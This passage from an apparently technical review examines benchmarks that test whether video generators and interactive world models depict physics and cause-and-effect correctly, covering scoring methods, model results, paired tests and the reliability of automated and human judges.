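| Wan2.2-5B | 0.307 | 0.470 | 0.346 | 0.065 | 0.205 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.319 | 0.171 | 0.380 | 0.147 | 0.199 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.205 | 0.130 | 0.148 |

A very crude generator that always gave both objects exactly the same motion would score 1 for the blocks and at least 0.93 for the cylinders, which should arrive only slightly apart. If the lengths, heights and masses in the other scenes differed by a factor of two, it would score between 0.67 and 0.83 for pendulums, springs, falls and bounces, and 0 for projectiles and collisions. Its average would be about 0.6, higher than that of any real generator in the table.

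The real generators miss the relation between the objects, and they often make the objects move differently where the law requires the same motion. The two best generators also did best on the blocks and cylinders, tests that a model could nearly pass by making the objects move identically. A high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model has learned why mass cancels out of the equation, since it may be ignoring mass.

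*Principia* also gives some evidence that size doesn't reliably improve physical consistency. The larger version had the higher average in both families, but the larger Cosmos model did worse on falls, bounces and collisions. The paper's statement that size doesn't improve physical consistency is too strong, given the higher averages.

### Forty measured experiments

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, extended this kind of measurement beyond mechanics to optics, fluids, melting, magnetism and surface tension. They designed 40 tasks, created a first frame for each with an image generator, and had eight video models each generate four clips per task, 1,280 in all. In most tasks, programs track the objects and compare ratios that don't depend on scale. For a ball thrown at 45 degrees, the greatest height should be a quarter of the horizontal distance travelled.

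A vision-language model first rates from 0 to 100 how consistent the clip is and whether the required events are visible. If this rating $C$ is at least 80, the clip's score combines it with the measured physical score $P$:

$$0.15\,C+0.85\,P.$$

Otherwise the clip gets only $0.15\,C$. A perfectly consistent clip with entirely wrong physics therefore scores 15.

Seedance 2.5 had the highest average, 57.8, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.5. CogVideoX1.5-5B came last with 18.8. All eight models scored above 93 on connected vessels, in which water should stand at the same height in each vessel. On free fall, every clip passed the consistency check, but the average score was 26.6. More than 12 of those points came from consistency, which leaves a physical score of roughly 14 to 17 out of 100.

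The averages hide a pattern that appears when one compares tasks with different correct answers:

| Task | Correct result | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating ice melts in fresh water | Level stays the same | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | Level falls | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Freshwater ice melts in salt water | Level rises | 46.9 | 0.0 | 57.5 |
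| Blocks of different mass slide down | They arrive together | 66.0 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| A solid sphere and a hoop roll down | The sphere arrives first | 32.0 | 40.8 | 30.4 |

Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so the level doesn't change when it melts in fresh water. If a stone is frozen into the ice, the level falls, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while it floats with the ice but only its own volume after it sinks. Seedance 2.5 was nearly perfect on the plain ice task and got no physical credit on the stone task. A generator that always kept the water level constant would get the same two results. Cosmos 3 Super got physical credit only in salt water, where the level should rise, which could happen if it showed the water rising whenever ice melted. These explanations are tentative because the physical score can average several measurements, and a clip may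 get credit for one of them even if the water level is wrong. MiniMax-H3's zeros aren't evidence of how it handles the water level, because its clips got no points for consistency either.

On the sliding and rolling tasks, all three models did much better when the objects should arrive together. The two tasks may not be equally strict, but the result fits the pattern in *Principia*.

### One clip or a pair

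A tester can guard against such lucky passes by giving credit only when a model gets two contrasting cases right, as in *PhysResponse*. *What-If World* (2026) scored nine generators on both single videos and pairs. On one criterion, the open model HunyuanVideo-1.5 scored 64.4 percent for single videos but 12.2 percent for pairs. If the two clips in a pair succeeded independently, both would be right about 41 percent of the time. The actual pair score is much lower, which suggests that the model often generated the same outcome for both cases. Grok Imagine did best on the paired test, with 51.7 percent overall.

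*SciWorldBench* (2026) describes this tendency as a bias towards repeating outcomes and attributes it to the models relying more on what usually follows from a scene's appearance than on the condition stated in the prompt. This agrees with the results of *PhysResponse* and *PhysWeep*, in which the requested gravity had almost no effect on the motion.

### Stating a consequence and showing it

When a generator shows the wrong outcome, it may have failed to work out what should happen or failed to turn the right answer into a video. *Thinking in Video* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested these abilities separately. One part presented a video scenario to the generator as a question about cause and effect, and the other checked whether the generator rendered the consequence as a consistent continuation.

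The open models produced plausible motion but almost always failed the explicit questions. The advanced closed systems did better, but their stated answers still matched their videos only to a limited degree. Models that generate sound as well as video expressed the correct causal reasoning more reliably in words than in video.

Neither result establishes what the video model itself has learned. The open generators were trained to make videos rather than answer questions, so a network could track the motion of a ball correctly and still fail the explicit test. The closed systems may answer better because a language model processes the prompt.

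Later studies tested how much of the failure disappears when the models are given the outcome. In *The Flip Test* (2026), every video model improved when the prompt stated the correct outcome, but all still made errors. The paper concludes that the models can largely draw the correct outcome but fail to infer it. The outcome could be inferred from the first frame alone, since a method that used the language model Gemini 4 Argon to measure the objects in that frame solved over 93 percent of the real pairs.

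*SciWorldBench* reports worse results for the models' ability to render outcomes in video. Two Cosmos models that produce both text and video predicted the correct outcomes far more often in text. Even when the prompt supplied the answer, the best of six open models reached only 33.3 percent accuracy in video. Current generators therefore seem to be limited both in predicting outcomes and in rendering them, and the size of each problem depends on the scenes.

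Hints had a comparable effect in *WorldReasonBench*. When Wu and colleagues described the expected change in the prompt, Sora 2's accuracy on the questions rose from 35.1 to 45.4 percent, and the open models gained 9.9 to 14.8 percentage points.

### Systems that respond to a user's actions

In an interactive world model such as Genie 4, the surroundings should react correctly to what the user does. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with instructions that state only the action, such as "move forward", and not its consequence. If the character walks into an object, a loose one should move, a flexible one should bend, and a rigid one should block the way.

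Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,474 cases. Six of the models respond only to camera movements, and five of the seven that accept keyboard-like actions can't reliably control a visible character. The tests of reactions therefore used the other two action-driven models and seven commercial generators that take a text prompt.

| Test (score out of 100) | WorldPlay | LingBot-World | Best text-driven generator |
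|---|---|---|---|
| Character moves as instructed | 49.8 | 55.5 | 37.3 (Veo 3.1) |
| Movement adapts to stairs and slopes | 27.5 | 24.3 | 64.4 (Vidu Q3) |
| Touched objects react correctly | 33.8 | 25.9 | 76.0 (Veo 3.1) |
| Physical processes continue correctly | 26.9 | 33.4 | 63.8 (Hailuo 2.3) |

The two systems that accept step-by-step actions controlled the character better than any text-driven generator, but their interventional accuracy was poor. Their characters often walked through objects or touched them without any effect. The comparison can't show that the keyboard interface caused this, because the systems also differ in their training and probably in size. Some of the commercial generators rewrite prompts before generating video, so a language model may have added the reaction that the tester left out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and state that their scores don't establish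 an internal causal representation.

The scores for objects and physical processes also include partial credit. A judge's checklist covers whether the action took place as well as whether the reaction was right, so a score of 33.8 doesn't mean that a third of the objects reacted correctly.

*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests world models against a stricter reference, a simulator built with the game engine Unity. It runs the same sequence of actions in both, then compares the world model's output with the simulator's record of where everything is. This comparison revealed weaknesses that standard measures of visual similarity miss. The simulator provides something close to a correct answer for every action, but only in scenes that someone has built in it.

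In a long sequence, the final event can appear without its cause, as when a generated glass shatters before the ball reaches it. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) therefore looks for the first serious error in the chain of events. A model whose first serious error comes late has preserved more of the causal process than one that fails at the start, even if both sequences end the same way.

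### How reliable the judges are

Motamed and colleagues did not use vision-language models as judges because the models weren't sensitive enough to violations of physics. *Principia* tested four newer models on videos that either obeyed or broke a physical relation. Gemini 3 Flash judged 66.1 percent correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.5 percent, Qwen-4B 54.1 percent and Qwen-32B 50.0 percent.

The judge in *WorldExam*, GPT-5.5, looks much better than the judges in *Principia*. Its checklist scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human raters' scores across 800 cases, and the correlation ranged from 0.70 for social reactions to 0.90 for completing a goal. This is probably because a checklist item such as "the ball moves after contact" concerns a visible event, whereas the judges in *Principia* had to compare times and distances. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4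 percent of questions about objects but only 64.6 percent of those about physics.

A judge can also agree with human raters because both miss the same errors. In *WorldExam*, the judge and the raters saw only 10 frames from each clip. A Veo 3.1 clip lasts 8 seconds (192 frames at 24 frames a second), so the frames they saw were almost 0.9 seconds apart. An object falls 1 m in 0.45 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two of those frames, and neither the judge nor the raters could notice if it took twice as long as it should.

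Human raters aren't a firm standard for physics. When a program's measurement differs from a person's judgment of a swing that is 10 percent too slow, the program may well be right. Gao and colleagues had people rate the physical correctness of 320 clips and compared how the ratings ordered 917 pairs of clips, with ties allowed. The human raters agreed with each other on 56.6 percent of the pairs. The measuring programs matched the reference rater on 51.6 percent, and a vision-language model that scored the clips directly matched on 43.4 percent.

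To check their measuring programs, Gao and colleagues ran them on 480 simple animations that obeyed the relevant laws. The average physical score was 97.5 out of 100, so the programs rarely fail a correct clip under clean conditions. The test included no incorrect animations, so it doesn't measure how often the programs pass one.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking even when the judge stays the same. In *WorldReasonBench*, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B produces both scores. For the first, it answers five to seven questions about each clip, and a separate step compares the answers with the correct ones. The score gives extra weight to questions about the order of events and their causes. For the second, it rates the clip's reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal, which count for 40, 30 and 30 percent. These are the five closed systems' results on cases about human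 behaviour:

| Generator | Questions about the clip | Rank | Quality rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 44.7 | 1 | 76.7 | 4 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 35.9 | 2 | 83.9 | 2 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.1 | 3 | 77.2 | 3 |
| Wan 2.6 | 34.5 | 4 | 64.2 | 5 |
| Kling | 32.5 | 5 | 87.2 | 1 |

Kling moves from last place to first and Sora 2 from first to fourth, so a developer could truthfully advertise either system as the best of the five on this part of the benchmark. On the questions, the gaps between second and fifth place are small enough to be partly chance, but Sora 2 leads Kling by 12 points.
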